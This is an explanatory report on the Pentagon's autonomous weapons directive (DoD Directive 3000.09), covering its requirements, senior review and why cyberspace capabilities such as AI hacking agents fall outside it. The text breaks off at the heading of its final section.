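# The exclusion of cyberspace capabilities from the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons (DoD Directive 3000.09)

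## What does the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive require, and of which weapons?

DoD Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", is the US Department of Defense's policy on weapons that can select and attack targets on their own. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012 and revised it on 25 January 2023. (Since September 2025 the government has also called the department the Department of War.) The directive sets standards for designing, testing and using such weapons. Three top officials must approve some of these weapons before the military may develop or field them. The directive has never applied to cyber systems.

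The directive excludes cyberspace capabilities, which are devices or programs, hardware or software, for creating an effect in or through computer networks. An AI hacking agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and carries out a network intrusion itself, choosing its actions as it goes. Similar independence in a missile or drone can trigger the directive's strictest rules. How much the cyber exclusion matters depends on what those rules require and which weapons they cover.

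### An order from the Pentagon to itself

A DoD directive is a standing instruction from the department's leadership to its own organisations. It is not a law, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. Ashton Carter signed the first version of Directive 3000.09 and Kathleen Hicks the second, each as Deputy Secretary of Defense, the Pentagon's second-ranking official. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive for 2023, writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that the Pentagon must review each directive every ten years and then cancel, extend or revise it.

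The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) applies to the office of the Secretary of Defense, the military departments, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands (including U.S. Cyber Command), the defense agencies and every other part of the Pentagon, but to nobody outside it. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the directive does not cover the CIA, which has been actively involved in using armed drones, and that no government-wide policy covers autonomous weapons in policing or border control.

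The Department of Defense published the first version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), on 21 November 2012, when no other country had published so detailed a policy on the subject. A change on 8 May 2017 only updated office titles and references. The 2023 revision changed more but kept the basic structure. By then the Pentagon had adopted ethical principles for AI and set up a new AI office, and the war in Ukraine had shown that jamming can cut remotely piloted weapons off from their operators. Neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version prohibits any type of autonomous weapon, but Horowitz says another reason for the revision was that hardly anyone understood the old text. Advocacy groups seemed to think the Pentagon was stockpiling killer robots, while many people inside the building believed the directive banned them.

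The 2023 version was still the core policy in June 2026, as Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense. A week before his letter, a presidential memorandum had ordered an update within 90 days.

### Which weapons count as autonomous

The definitions depend on what the operator has chosen, not on how sophisticated the weapon is. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a briefing paper from Congress's research staff, also notes that sophistication is not a criterion.

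A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. With the AIM-120 air-to-air missile, for example, a pilot picks the enemy aircraft and the missile steers itself to it. Such a weapon may itself find and track possible targets, rank the ones an operator has selected, and time the shot, as long as a person chooses what to attack.

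An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. Horowitz describes a future missile for places where radio links do not work. After a crew launches it, the missile turns on its seeker and uses a computer-vision algorithm to look for a target, and nobody can call it back.

The directive calls an autonomous weapon "operator-supervised" if an operator can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. One example is the Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided Gatling gun that has defended ships since 1980. A person normally controls it directly, but when more missiles or aircraft are coming in than anyone could track, the operator can switch it to an automatic mode in which it selects and fires at threats by itself.

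The 2012 directive never defined a "specific target group", which left the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons unclear. The 2023 directive's definition covers a particular flight of enemy aircraft but not a model of aircraft. A missile that will attack only the four bombers an operator has pointed out is therefore semi-autonomous, while one that will attack any bomber of that model it comes across is autonomous, even if both carry the same seeker. In *NOTEWORTHY*, a line-by-line commentary on the new text, Paul Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, calls this definition the directive's most significant clarification.

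### Human judgment, without a human in the loop

Every covered weapon must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase dates from 2012, and the 2023 revision kept it unchanged. It has been central to the American position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.

The human judgment that the directive requires can come before an attack, when a commander authorises the use of force and an operator decides to launch the weapon or switch it on. A person does not have to approve each attack, though many people read the requirement that way. The usual term for that arrangement, "human in the loop", appears nowhere in the directive, and Horowitz writes that the omission was intentional. With Phalanx, one person authorises the system to protect the ship and another turns on the automatic mode, but nobody approves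 the individual bursts. Horowitz also gives a harder case, in which a commander sends out an uncrewed combat aircraft to hunt enemy bombers and it fires once it has identified them. On his reading, the commander who ordered the mission supplied the judgment and is responsible for the result.

The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) also interprets the standard as requiring a person to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then act by itself. Some people, even inside the Pentagon, still read the directive as requiring a human in the loop. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told the news site NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

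A US government paper of 2018, quoted in the *Defense Primer*, called the word "appropriate" flexible and said that the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. Human Rights Watch objects that neither version of the directive explains what an appropriate level is or who decides. That seems right as a reading of the text. In practice, the people who design the weapon have to decide and, where senior review applies, so do the three officials who must confirm that the design is good enough.

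### The duties that come with every covered weapon

A common set of duties applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons alike, whichever purchasing route a programme takes.

The largest requirement is testing. The service that develops a weapon must check its hardware and software against the design, then test the whole system in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts and takes countermeasures. Testers must look for unanticipated emergent behaviour. If the weapon contains AI, they must also confirm that its developers can quickly reprogram it on new data. Once the weapon is in use, the service must watch for changes in the system or its surroundings that require more testing.

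A weapon must also complete its engagements within a period and an area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. The 2012 directive limited only time. Scharre reads the addition of geography to mean that the Pentagon cannot field an autonomous weapon that is unbounded in time or area.

The controls must make sense to a trained operator, clearly divide tasks between person and machine, give transparent feedback on the system's status, and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Since 2023, the relevant staff must also be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources. Scharre connects that requirement to deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, whose workings are often hard to explain.

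Lawyers must review the purchase or modification of any covered weapon for consistency with domestic and international law, especially the law of war. The services must certify that operators have been properly trained. Designers must guard against tampering and reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures, chiefly unintended engagements, in which the weapon uses force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, or causes unacceptable collateral damage. The glossary to the 2023 directive allows for "acceptable levels" of risk rather than requiring zero failures, and adds that minimising failure does not mean never engaging targets.

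The 2012 directive required measures that would "ensure" these results. The 2023 directive requires only measures that "provide sufficient confidence" in them, which both Scharre and Human Rights Watch consider weaker. Horowitz says the testing rules follow what the Pentagon already requires of weapons in general. If so, what is lost by excluding a system from the directive depends a good deal on which other rules apply to it.

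### Senior review

Some autonomous weapons must also be approved twice by senior officials. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree before formal development begins. Before the weapon is fielded, the Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman decide again, this time with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment. The officials review a list of points covering human judgment, risks to anything that is not a target, testing, security and the law. Under the 2012 directive, the Chairman took part instead of the Vice Chairman, along with a single under secretary for acquisition and technology, a post that the Pentagon split in two in 2018.

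Formal development starts fairly late. In major programmes it begins at "Milestone B", the decision to move from maturing the technology to engineering a product, and in smaller ones it begins after the preliminary design review. Research, experiments and early prototypes come earlier and need no senior approval, as Horowitz stresses. Fielding is defined broadly and includes putting a prototype into operational use, so calling a weapon experimental does not exempt it from the second approval.

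The 2012 directive left unclear where a programme should send a request and whom to ask whether a weapon needed review. The 2023 directive sends requests to the under secretary for policy and creates a working group, which advises the services and supports the three officials but does not make the decisions. It also requires the acquisition office to have programmes document why a weapon is exempt. Scharre compares this to adding a box to the paperwork, so that somebody at least has to ask. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense he thought the clearer procedure was meant as a green light for commanders and project managers, since they would now know what requirements they had to meet.

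A new version of an approved weapon has to go through both stages again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected countermeasures have changed so substantially that it falls outside what the officials approved. Scharre considers this addition especially important. It could matter more than the first review for software that its developers update often.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive senior review in cases of urgent military need, a provision Scharre calls an escape clause. Under the 2012 directive, the three reviewing officials had to request the waiver together, and it could not remove the legal review. Since 2023, any one of the three under secretaries or the Vice Chairman may request it, and the directive no longer includes the sentence protecting the legal review. This change may matter less than it appears to, because the waiver covers only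 the requirements of senior review. The services still have a separate duty to conduct legal reviews, and the testing rules still apply.

### Excused from review, or outside the directive altogether

Paragraph 1.2.d of the 2023 directive excuses four classes of weapon from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms, or installations with people in them, against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they select only equipment as targets and never people;
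- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed craft, again only against equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for which the 2012 directive gave some forms of electronic attack as an example.

Phalanx belongs to the second class. The third is new, and Scharre observes that it lets the Pentagon put a supervised autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vessel without special approval, which the old text did not allow.

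Paragraph 1.1.b lists what the directive does not apply to: cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms such as surveillance drones, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines, unexploded ordnance, and systems that are not weapons.

| Kind of system | Example | General duties | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon in none of the four classes | A missile that searches for its own target | Apply | Required twice, unless waived |
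| Weapon in one of the four classes of paragraph 1.2.d | Phalanx | Apply | Not required |
| Anything listed in paragraph 1.1.b | A mine, or a cyberspace capability | Do not apply | Not required |

The second and third rows are easy to confuse because neither kind of system needs review by the three officials. They differ in the directive's other requirements. The Navy still has to test Phalanx, keep its engagements within limits of time and area, give the crew a way to turn it off and have a lawyer review any modification. The directive requires none of this for a cyberspace capability, though other rules may. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives cyber weapons as an example of systems exempt from senior review, which is true but understates how much of the directive they are excluded from.

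A weapon that is exempt from senior review can also lose its exemption. Combatant commanders may not use or modify such a weapon in a way that takes it outside its exempt class unless it gets senior approval. A semi-autonomous missile that gains an autonomous mode may then need review. The same change would not bring a hacking tool under the directive, because the cyber exclusion covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous capabilities. A developer could turn a program that a person directs step by step into an AI agent that chooses its own way through a network, and the directive still wouldn't cover it.

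### What is known of the reviews

No weapon seems to have gone through senior review in the directive's first decade. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to do so. FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reports that in 2022 Horowitz, by then the official in charge of the policy, confirmed that no part of the department had triggered the full process. This is weak evidence that the military had no interest in such weapons. Many insiders thought the directive banned them, and there was no clear office to send a request to, so some teams may never have asked for a review.

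Officials' answers about the review changed after the directive was revised. In August 2023 a senior defence official said at a conference that "we have started that process" but that the details were classified, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*. The following month a spokesperson would not discuss the process for any particular weapon. In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* still described the department as largely unforthcoming about how it applies the directive. CSIS calls the review incredibly rigorous, while Horowitz calls it a simple checklist based on existing rules. Outsiders cannot tell which description is more accurate because there is no official public list of weapons that passed or failed.

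Congress has given itself a better view. It has enacted three reporting requirements, each as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defence policy:

- *FY2024 NDAA, Section 251* (2023) obliges the Secretary of Defense to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, with the reasons for it.
- *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066* requires a yearly report on lethal autonomous weapons, with the first due by 31 December 2025 and the requirement ending on 31 December 2029. Each report must list the systems that senior officials have approved under the directive, those that received a waiver, those under review and those that were not approved.
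- *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* requires written notice of any waiver within 30 days, including the rationale, a description of the weapon and how long the waiver should last. It also adds legal reviews to the yearly report.

The yearly reports and the waiver notices must be unclassified, but each may include a classified annex, so the most informative parts could stay secret.

Both also depend on the directive's scope, since they cover approvals, reviews and waivers under Directive 3000.09 or its successor. A cyberspace capability needs no approval under the directive, and therefore no waiver, so the Pentagon could field an AI hacking agent without having to mention it in either.

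## Which systems does the cyber exclusion take out?

The cyber exclusion is a single line, and the directive neither defines "cyberspace capabilities" nor gives an example. The exclusion's scope depends on how other Pentagon documents define the term and on what the directive would cover without it.

### The 2012 and 2023 wordings

In 2012 the Department of Defense excluded "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace systems for cyberspace operations" from the directive. In 2023 it shortened this wording to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities".

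The official meanings of these terms come from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Cyberspace Operations* (2018), the military's doctrine on the subject, which supplies entries to the DoD Dictionary of military terms:

- Cyberspace is the global domain of interdependent information technology networks and the data on them. It includes the internet, telecommunications networks, computer systems, and the processors and controllers embedded in other machines.
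- A cyberspace capability is a device or computer program designed to create an effect in or through cyberspace.
- Cyberspace operations are the use of cyberspace capabilities where the primary purpose is to achieve objectives in or through cyberspace.

The 2012 wording excluded a system only if it was "for cyberspace operations". The 2023 wording drops that condition. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine describes many activities that use cyberspace capabilities without being part of a cyberspace mission, such as running a command-and-control system, sending an email or taking an online course. Read literally, the 2023 exclusion therefore covers some software that the 2012 one did not, such as the program a headquarters uses to send orders to its missile batteries. But the doctrine isn't entirely consistent, because it also counts the Pentagon's ordinary business in cyberspace as a kind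 of cyberspace operation, which would make the two wordings nearly equivalent.

Neither version of the directive explains the choice of words. The 2023 drafters most likely used "cyberspace capability" because it had entered the DoD Dictionary with the 2018 doctrine, giving them a standard term that the 2012 drafters lacked. The change probably has little practical effect, because most of the additional software it excludes is not a weapon, and the 2023 directive excludes non-weapons separately.

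The literal reading would exclude too much. A missile's guidance computer is an embedded processor, and so part of cyberspace. If every program that affected such a processor were a cyberspace capability, the exclusion would remove the targeting software from every autonomous weapon, and the directive's rules on testing software and AI would apply to almost nothing. The exclusion makes sense only if it covers tools whose purpose is to have an effect in or through cyberspace. This is an interpretation, but it is hard to see another that leaves the directive intact.

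The new wording could be narrower in one respect, because the definition depends on what a tool was designed to do. A general-purpose AI model that a unit instructs to break into a network might be a borderline case. But the definition is so broad that any program that runs commands on other computers probably meets it.

### Why the exclusion matters only for weapons

The directive applies to "lethal or non-lethal, kinetic or non-kinetic, force" by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. Kinetic force is the kind a missile or bullet delivers. The military uses the word "fires" for the use of weapons or similar means against a target, and Bobenrieth and Watts (2024) write in *US military legal doctrine and the emerging wartime cyber environment* that non-kinetic fires typically rely on electromagnetic or cyber tools. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also class a cyberspace attack as a form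 of fires, and say that some missions may amount to a use of force that damages or destroys enemy systems. Without the cyber exclusion, the directive's general wording would therefore cover at least some hacking tools.

The cyber exclusion matters only for tools that would otherwise count as weapon systems. Paragraph 1.1.b(7), new in the 2023 version, separately excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", so a program that only maps a network or copies files would be outside the directive even without the cyber exclusion. If the Pentagon deleted the cyber exclusion and changed nothing else, the directive would cover an autonomous program built to wreck a power station's controls, but probably not one built for espionage.

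The separate exclusion for cyberspace capabilities is only weak evidence that the Pentagon regards some cyber tools as weapons, because the list also excludes unarmed surveillance drones, which are not weapon systems. The Department of Defense's *Cyber Operations* (2015), a chapter of its Law of War Manual, is more direct. It describes placing "capabilities or weapons" in a network ahead of an operation, and gives malicious code as an example.

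### When does a hacking tool count as a weapon?

The directive refers readers to the DoD Dictionary for the meaning of "weapon system" but does not say how to apply the term to software. Military lawyers have had to deal with that question anyway, because they must check whether new weapons are legal.

The U.S. Air Force's *Legal Reviews of Weapons and Cyber Capabilities* (2011) defined weapons as devices designed to kill, injure, disable or temporarily incapacitate people, or to destroy, damage or temporarily incapacitate property. Malware that disables a generator would seem to fit that definition, but the Air Force did not have to decide whether it did, because it defined "cyber capability" separately and required a legal review of both weapons and cyber capabilities. A cyber capability was any device or software payload intended to disrupt, deny, degrade, negate, impair or destroy an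 adversary's computer systems, data, activities or capabilities. The rule excluded tools meant solely to give access to a computer system for collecting data.

This rule depended on the effect the Air Force wanted, regardless of how a tool got into a network or how independently it operated. The distinction between the two categories outlasted the 2011 text. *Air Force Cyber Law Primer* (Davis and Biller, 2022) still lists reviews of "weapons that employ cyber capabilities" separately from reviews of cyber capabilities.

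Sorting cyber tools by intended effect is difficult. Kurt Sanger, a Marine officer at U.S. Cyber Command, and Peter Pascucci, a Navy lawyer, drafted a command instruction on cyber weapons. In Articles of War's *Hays Parks's Influence on Cyberspace Operations Capabilities*, they point out that there is no internationally established definition of a weapon, even for physical arms. They also say that a simple change to the code can turn a spying tool into one that deletes data or blocks communications. If an AI hacking agent can already choose among many actions on a network, an operator could perhaps switch it from espionage to sabotage by changing its instructions, without changing its code. A legal classification based on the agent's original purpose would then no longer match its use.

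Whether the tool is a weapon is a separate question from whether using it would be an "attack" under the law of war. Bobenrieth and Watts report that, under the Law of War Manual, cyber operations with only temporary or reversible effects are not attacks, and that the manual has no separate test for cyber attacks. Israel requires physical damage for an operation to count as an attack, while France counts even a temporary loss of service. The directive, however, covers non-lethal and non-kinetic force, and the Air Force's 2011 definition of a weapon included devices that incapacitate equipment only temporarily. A program that shuts down an air-defence network for an hour could therefore be a weapon even if American lawyers would not call its use an attack.

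### Five cases near the boundary

The table gives the most plausible reading of the 2023 directive for five kinds of autonomous system. The third column shows the reading if the Pentagon deleted the cyber exclusion but kept the others.

| System | Does the directive cover it? | Without the cyber exclusion | How firm is the reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware that damages machinery | No | Yes | Firm |
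| Radar jammer | Yes | Yes | Firm for noise, doubtful for signals that carry code |
| Drone that delivers malware and has no other weapon | Probably not | Yes, if the malware counts as a weapon | Moderate |
| Defensive program that acts only on the Pentagon's own networks | No | Probably not | Firm with the exclusion, fairly firm without it |
| Software that picks targets for missiles | Probably, if it can also order the launch | The same | Weak |

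Malware that damages machinery is the clearest example of a weapon that only the cyber exclusion keeps out of the directive. The definition of a cyberspace capability includes effects "through" cyberspace as well as in it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff explain that changing or destroying the computers that control a physical process can have cascading physical effects. The exclusion has no exception for physical damage or deaths. The directive's rules apply to a missile that finds and destroys a pumping station on its own, but not to a program that finds the same station and ruins the pumps through their controllers.

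A radar jammer transmits energy that drowns out the returning signal, without touching the radar's software. The 2012 directive exempted some electronic attack from senior review, so it must have covered electronic attack. The 2023 text keeps the exemption but no longer names electronic attack as an example. Joint doctrine also treats electronic attack and cyberspace attack as different kinds of fires, which planners must keep from interfering with each other.

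Like jamming, a cyberspace attack can travel by radio, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff give the disruption of enemy air defences as an example. A transmitter that sends data to make a radar's computer misbehave is probably a cyberspace capability. One pod under an aircraft's wing might both jam a radar and send it such data, and the directive has no rule for mixed systems. It would be sensible to apply the directive's requirements at least to the jamming.

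Some networks have no outside connection, so getting into them may require being physically close. A drone could fly itself to a building and transmit malware to such a network inside. The exclusion covers the malware. It may also cover the drone, since a cyberspace capability can be any combination of hardware and software. The directive also excludes unarmed platforms, which would include the drone if the malware is not a weapon.

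A lawyer could reasonably argue that the directive covers the drone as a weapon system with a non-kinetic payload, because choosing a building and flying to it are physical acts. That reading seems less natural when the drone's only function is to get code into a network. If the drone also carries explosives, the directive applies to it as an armed system, but it is unclear whether testers would have to examine the malware.

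The exclusion covers defensive programs too, because the definition of a cyberspace capability isn't limited to offensive tools. Joint doctrine distinguishes "internal defensive measures", such as blocking malware or isolating a compromised machine, from "response actions", which take place outside the defended network without the permission of the affected system's owner. The exclusion covers both. But a program that only closes ports on the Pentagon's own computers would probably fall outside the directive even without the exclusion, because it uses no force against anyone.

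Air Force lawyers call some defensive tools "weapon systems", as in the section of Davis and Biller's primer on "Defensive Cyber Weapon Systems", but the name alone should not settle whether the directive applies. A program that followed an intruder back to a foreign server and disabled it would be a much stronger candidate for coverage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that some response actions can rise to a use of force, and the cyber exclusion may be the only thing keeping such a program out of the directive.

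### Software that chooses targets for other weapons

Targeting software is the hardest of the five cases. The 2012 exclusion did not obviously cover it, because running a command-and-control system is not normally a cyberspace mission. Under the 2023 wording, someone could argue that targeting software is a cyberspace capability because it is a computer program with effects in a network. The better reading is that it is not one, because its purpose is a missile strike and the network only carries the order.

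Whether the software is a weapon system or part of one seems to depend on who selects the target. If the software recommends targets and an officer selects among them, it looks like an aid to the officer, and the missile remains semi-autonomous. If the software selects a target and orders the launch itself, then the software, launcher and missile together fit the definition of an autonomous weapon system. The directive already allows for weapons spread across a network. For example, its exemption for defending installations includes weapons located elsewhere. But it does not say whether a targeting program that the Pentagon buys separately from any missile needs its own review.

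CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, argues that software that commands weapons should count as an autonomous weapon system in its own right. The directive defines these systems by what they do, not what they are made of. Bondar and Mande write that in practice people still apply the definition to the drone or munition that delivers the force, while the decisions are moving into software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and determines when to strike. Their proposed definition would cover any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or is the software commanding one.

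Their main evidence is the war in Ukraine, where they say drones carry out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. Ukraine's Delta software combines data from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and other sources. In March 2026, the Pentagon made the Maven Smart System, which supports intelligence and targeting, a formal programme. These examples show how central such software has become, but not that it already carries out attacks by itself, and the proposal is mostly about what the software will soon do. By the paper's own account, a typical strike with a first-person-view drone still takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to engage.

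The argument is persuasive for software that can order a strike, since it would be odd to test the missile but not the program that orders its use, and less persuasive for software that only advises. The authors also say that any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction" would fall within the directive. Taken literally, that could include a lot of ordinary planning software.

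CSIS does not discuss the cyber exclusion or hacking tools. Its reasoning extends easily to them, since an AI hacking agent that picks a server and destroys its data is also software that selects and engages a target. But the proposal would change the definition of an autonomous weapon system, while the exclusion is in the section that sets the directive's scope. A hacking agent could meet the new definition and still be outside the directive. The Pentagon would also need to state that targeting software is not a cyberspace capability, or the exclusion might remove the programs the new definition was meant to cover.

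Bondar and Mande expect this software eventually to choose between kinetic and non-kinetic means. A program assigned to disable an air-defence radar might then launch a missile or start a hacking tool. Under their definition, the directive would cover the program that made the choice, but the hacking tool would remain excluded. If the same program also carried out the hacking, the Pentagon would have to decide whether the exclusion applied to the whole program or only to the part that did the hacking.

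## Why was cyber left out in 2012, and why did the 2023 revision keep it out?

Neither version of the directive gives a reason for excluding cyber, so the explanations here come from later statements by two people closely involved. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, wrote that adding cyber would probably have left the Pentagon with no policy at all. Michael Horowitz, whose office handled the 2023 revision, said that other policies already governed cyber systems.

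The two men gave different reasons, and each was explaining only the decision he had worked on. The table shows grades for their reasons and for some other possible explanations that neither man gave.

| Possible reason | For leaving cyber out in 2012 | For keeping it out in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding cyber would have made the policy too hard to agree | Stated by Scharre | Inferred from context |
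| Other rules dealt with cyber | Inferred from context | Stated by Horowitz |
| Cyber operations have to move fast | Inferred from context, on weak evidence | Speculation |
| The directive was meant for physical weapons | Inferred from the text | Inferred from the text |
| The directive was meant for lethal weapons | Speculation, and the text contradicts it | Speculation, and the text contradicts it |
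| Cyber weapons are secret | Speculation | Speculation |

### The drafters' reason in 2012

In the cyberspace chapter of *Army of None* (2018), Scharre writes that the drafters left cyber out because they expected that getting any new policy on autonomy through the bureaucracy would be hard enough. Including cyber operations, he writes, would have "multiplied the complexity of the problem", and the group would very likely have accomplished nothing. He says the drafters did not consider autonomous cyberweapons uninteresting or unimportant.

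He describes the problem as combining two subjects that people barely understood separately. Countries were still working out how to behave towards each other in cyberspace, cyber experts disagreed about what a "cyberweapon" was, and autonomous weapons were a new idea too. A group that wanted to cover cyber would have had to decide which programs counted as weapons before it could say which needed approval. Part of what he means by bureaucratic difficulty may be that cyber would have brought in too many offices, although he does not say so.

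This account is the best evidence about the 2012 decision. It comes from the person who led the drafting, and it is not especially flattering, since he admits that the group left out something it considered important in order to get the rest agreed. But he published it six years later, and other members of the group may have had other reasons. He also could not have published any classified reason.

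Scharre's other remarks fit this account. In Carnegie Council's *Army of None*, a 2018 public talk about the book, the host asked whether people should worry more about autonomous weapons in cyberspace than on the ground. Scharre said that he did, and that military leaders sometimes talk as if automating cyberspace were fine. He may not have held this view in 2012, but the remarks make it hard to believe that he left cyber out because he saw no danger in it.

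The drafters could not have simply overlooked cyber, either. In 2010, security researchers discovered Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. In June 2012, five months before the directive came out, The New York Times reported that the United States and Israel had built it. Scharre calls Stuxnet a "very autonomous cybersystem" in the same talk. The 2012 directive also explicitly mentions autonomous cyber systems, so the drafters had evidently thought of them.

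### Cyber rules were being written elsewhere

In the autumn of 2012 the government was also rewriting its rules for cyber operations, through separate channels. Defense Secretary Leon Panetta told business leaders in New York on 11 October that the Pentagon was finalising the most comprehensive change to its cyber rules of engagement in seven years (*Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack*, 2012). Rules of engagement tell commanders when and how they may use force. The new ones were supposed to make the department "more agile" and able to confront major threats quickly.

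A few days later President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20, a classified order on cyber operations. *Obama signs secret directive to help thwart cyberattacks* (Nakashima, 2012) revealed the order's existence in The Washington Post on 14 November, a week before the Pentagon issued the autonomous weapons directive. An unclassified summary released in 2013 describes "principles and processes for the use of cyber operations", according to *White House Releases Unclassified Summary of Presidential Cybersecurity Directive* (2013) by EPIC, a privacy group that had been seeking the full text.

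Scharre's group may have left cyber to the people writing these rules. This is an inference, because Scharre does not mention them in his explanation. One weakness of the inference is that the presidential order and the rules of engagement dealt mainly with when the military could act and who had to approve, rather than how to design and test a tool.

The same events support Scharre's own explanation more strongly. Nakashima reported that the presidential order was an attempt to settle years of debate among government agencies over who could do what in cyberspace, and with what level of permission. Some State Department officials worried about infringing other countries' sovereignty. Intelligence agencies did not want operations to disrupt their information gathering. The Pentagon, which had come to regard cyberspace as a military domain like land or sea, wanted flexibility.

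Bringing cyber into the weapons directive could have reopened some of these arguments. The State Department's objections might not have mattered much, since it has no vote on an internal Pentagon directive, but some of the same conflict existed inside the Pentagon. Panetta noted in his speech that General Keith Alexander led both U.S. Cyber Command, which conducts military cyber operations, and the National Security Agency, which collects intelligence. This lends some support to the idea that cyber would have involved too many offices, though Scharre doesn't make that claim himself.

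Leaving out a difficult subject to finish something was apparently not unusual in this field. Tim Sample, a former CIA analyst then at the research organisation Battelle, discussed the cyber legislation of the time in Arms Control Today's *Pentagon's Cybersecurity Role Clarified*. He said the administration or Congress ends up taking the steps it thinks it can accomplish, rather than those the big picture requires.

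### Did the Pentagon want cyber weapons to act faster?

Within days, Nextgov's *Pentagon exempts cyber weapons from collateral damage directive* offered another explanation. It concluded that the exclusion gave military programmers more flexibility to automate cyber operations, so that officials could launch them faster. According to the article, the Pentagon had been pushing for more autonomy in its offensive computer systems because threats develop in real time and it had too few specialists to do the work by hand. The article also warned that mistakes could go unchecked if the computers malfunctioned.

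Its main evidence was Plan X, a programme at the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) to develop a system for planning and managing cyber operations. Nextgov reported that DARPA's request for proposals asked how planners could mark actions for the system to carry out "without operator monitoring", and how a mission program could keep operating by itself if it lost communications. Threatpost's *DARPA Seeks Revolution, Not Evolution, in Cyberspace Capabilities* quotes another passage, which states that cyberspace "operates at machine speed, not human speed". The official notice, DARPA's *Foundational Cyberwarfare (Plan X)* (2012), is dated 21 November 2012, the day the Pentagon issued the directive.

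The Pentagon clearly wanted more automation in cyber operations, but it is much less clear that this is why the directive excludes them. Only the matching dates suggest a link between the two documents. Plan X was also a research programme, and the directive requires no senior approval for research, so the programme could have gone ahead even if the directive had covered cyber.

A bigger problem with the speed explanation is that the drafters already had a way to handle weapons that must act faster than people can. They exempted Phalanx and similar defences from senior review but not from the directive's other requirements. If speed had been the only concern, they could have done the same for cyber weapons instead of excluding them from the whole directive.

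In later interviews, senior officials were open to more autonomy in cyberspace but disagreed on how much. In *Army of None*, Scharre reports that Bradford Tousley, an official at DARPA, saw a role for it only in defensive operations. Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, was willing to go further. He compared automated cyber counterattacks to Aegis, a Navy system that can shoot down incoming missiles by itself. Scharre attributes this disagreement to how unclear the subject was. That again fits his explanation of the exclusion better than a deliberate plan to free cyber weapons from human control.

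Nextgov also overstated the exclusion's effect when it said the Pentagon was "permitting less human control" over systems that deploy malware. The exclusion means only that this directive's requirements do not apply to those systems. How much human control the Pentagon permits also depends on its other rules.

### Physical weapons, lethal weapons and secrecy

The drafters were thinking mostly about physical weapons. The 2012 directive's statement of purpose referred to "manned and unmanned platforms", as Scharre points out in his commentary on the 2023 version, and its exemptions are about protecting bases and ships. Discussion of the directive had a similar focus. In its notice of the 2012 directive, the Federation of American Scientists cited a report on unmanned systems such as drones, published the previous summer by the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers. In that report,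 the board urged the Pentagon to use autonomy more aggressively.

The drafters' focus on drones and missiles helps explain why the directive's rules do not fit software easily. It explains the exclusion less well, because drafters who had only those weapons in mind would not have needed to exclude anything else. Perhaps they noticed that their general wording could cover cyber weapons and added the exclusion to prevent that. This would be consistent with Scharre's account, but he does not describe how the exclusion came about.

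A focus on lethal weapons is a worse explanation, because the directive also covers weapons that kill nobody, such as radar jammers.

The explanation with the least support is secrecy, the idea that the Pentagon left cyber out because its cyber operations were highly classified in 2012 and it didn't want a public document to set rules for its hacking tools. Neither Scharre nor Horowitz has given this as a reason, and the Pentagon can apply public rules to secret weapons. It published the directive's review process while refusing to say which weapons had been through it. It also advertised Plan X openly, which it probably wouldn't have done if it had wanted to avoid any public mention of automated cyber operations.

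### The reason for keeping the exclusion in 2023

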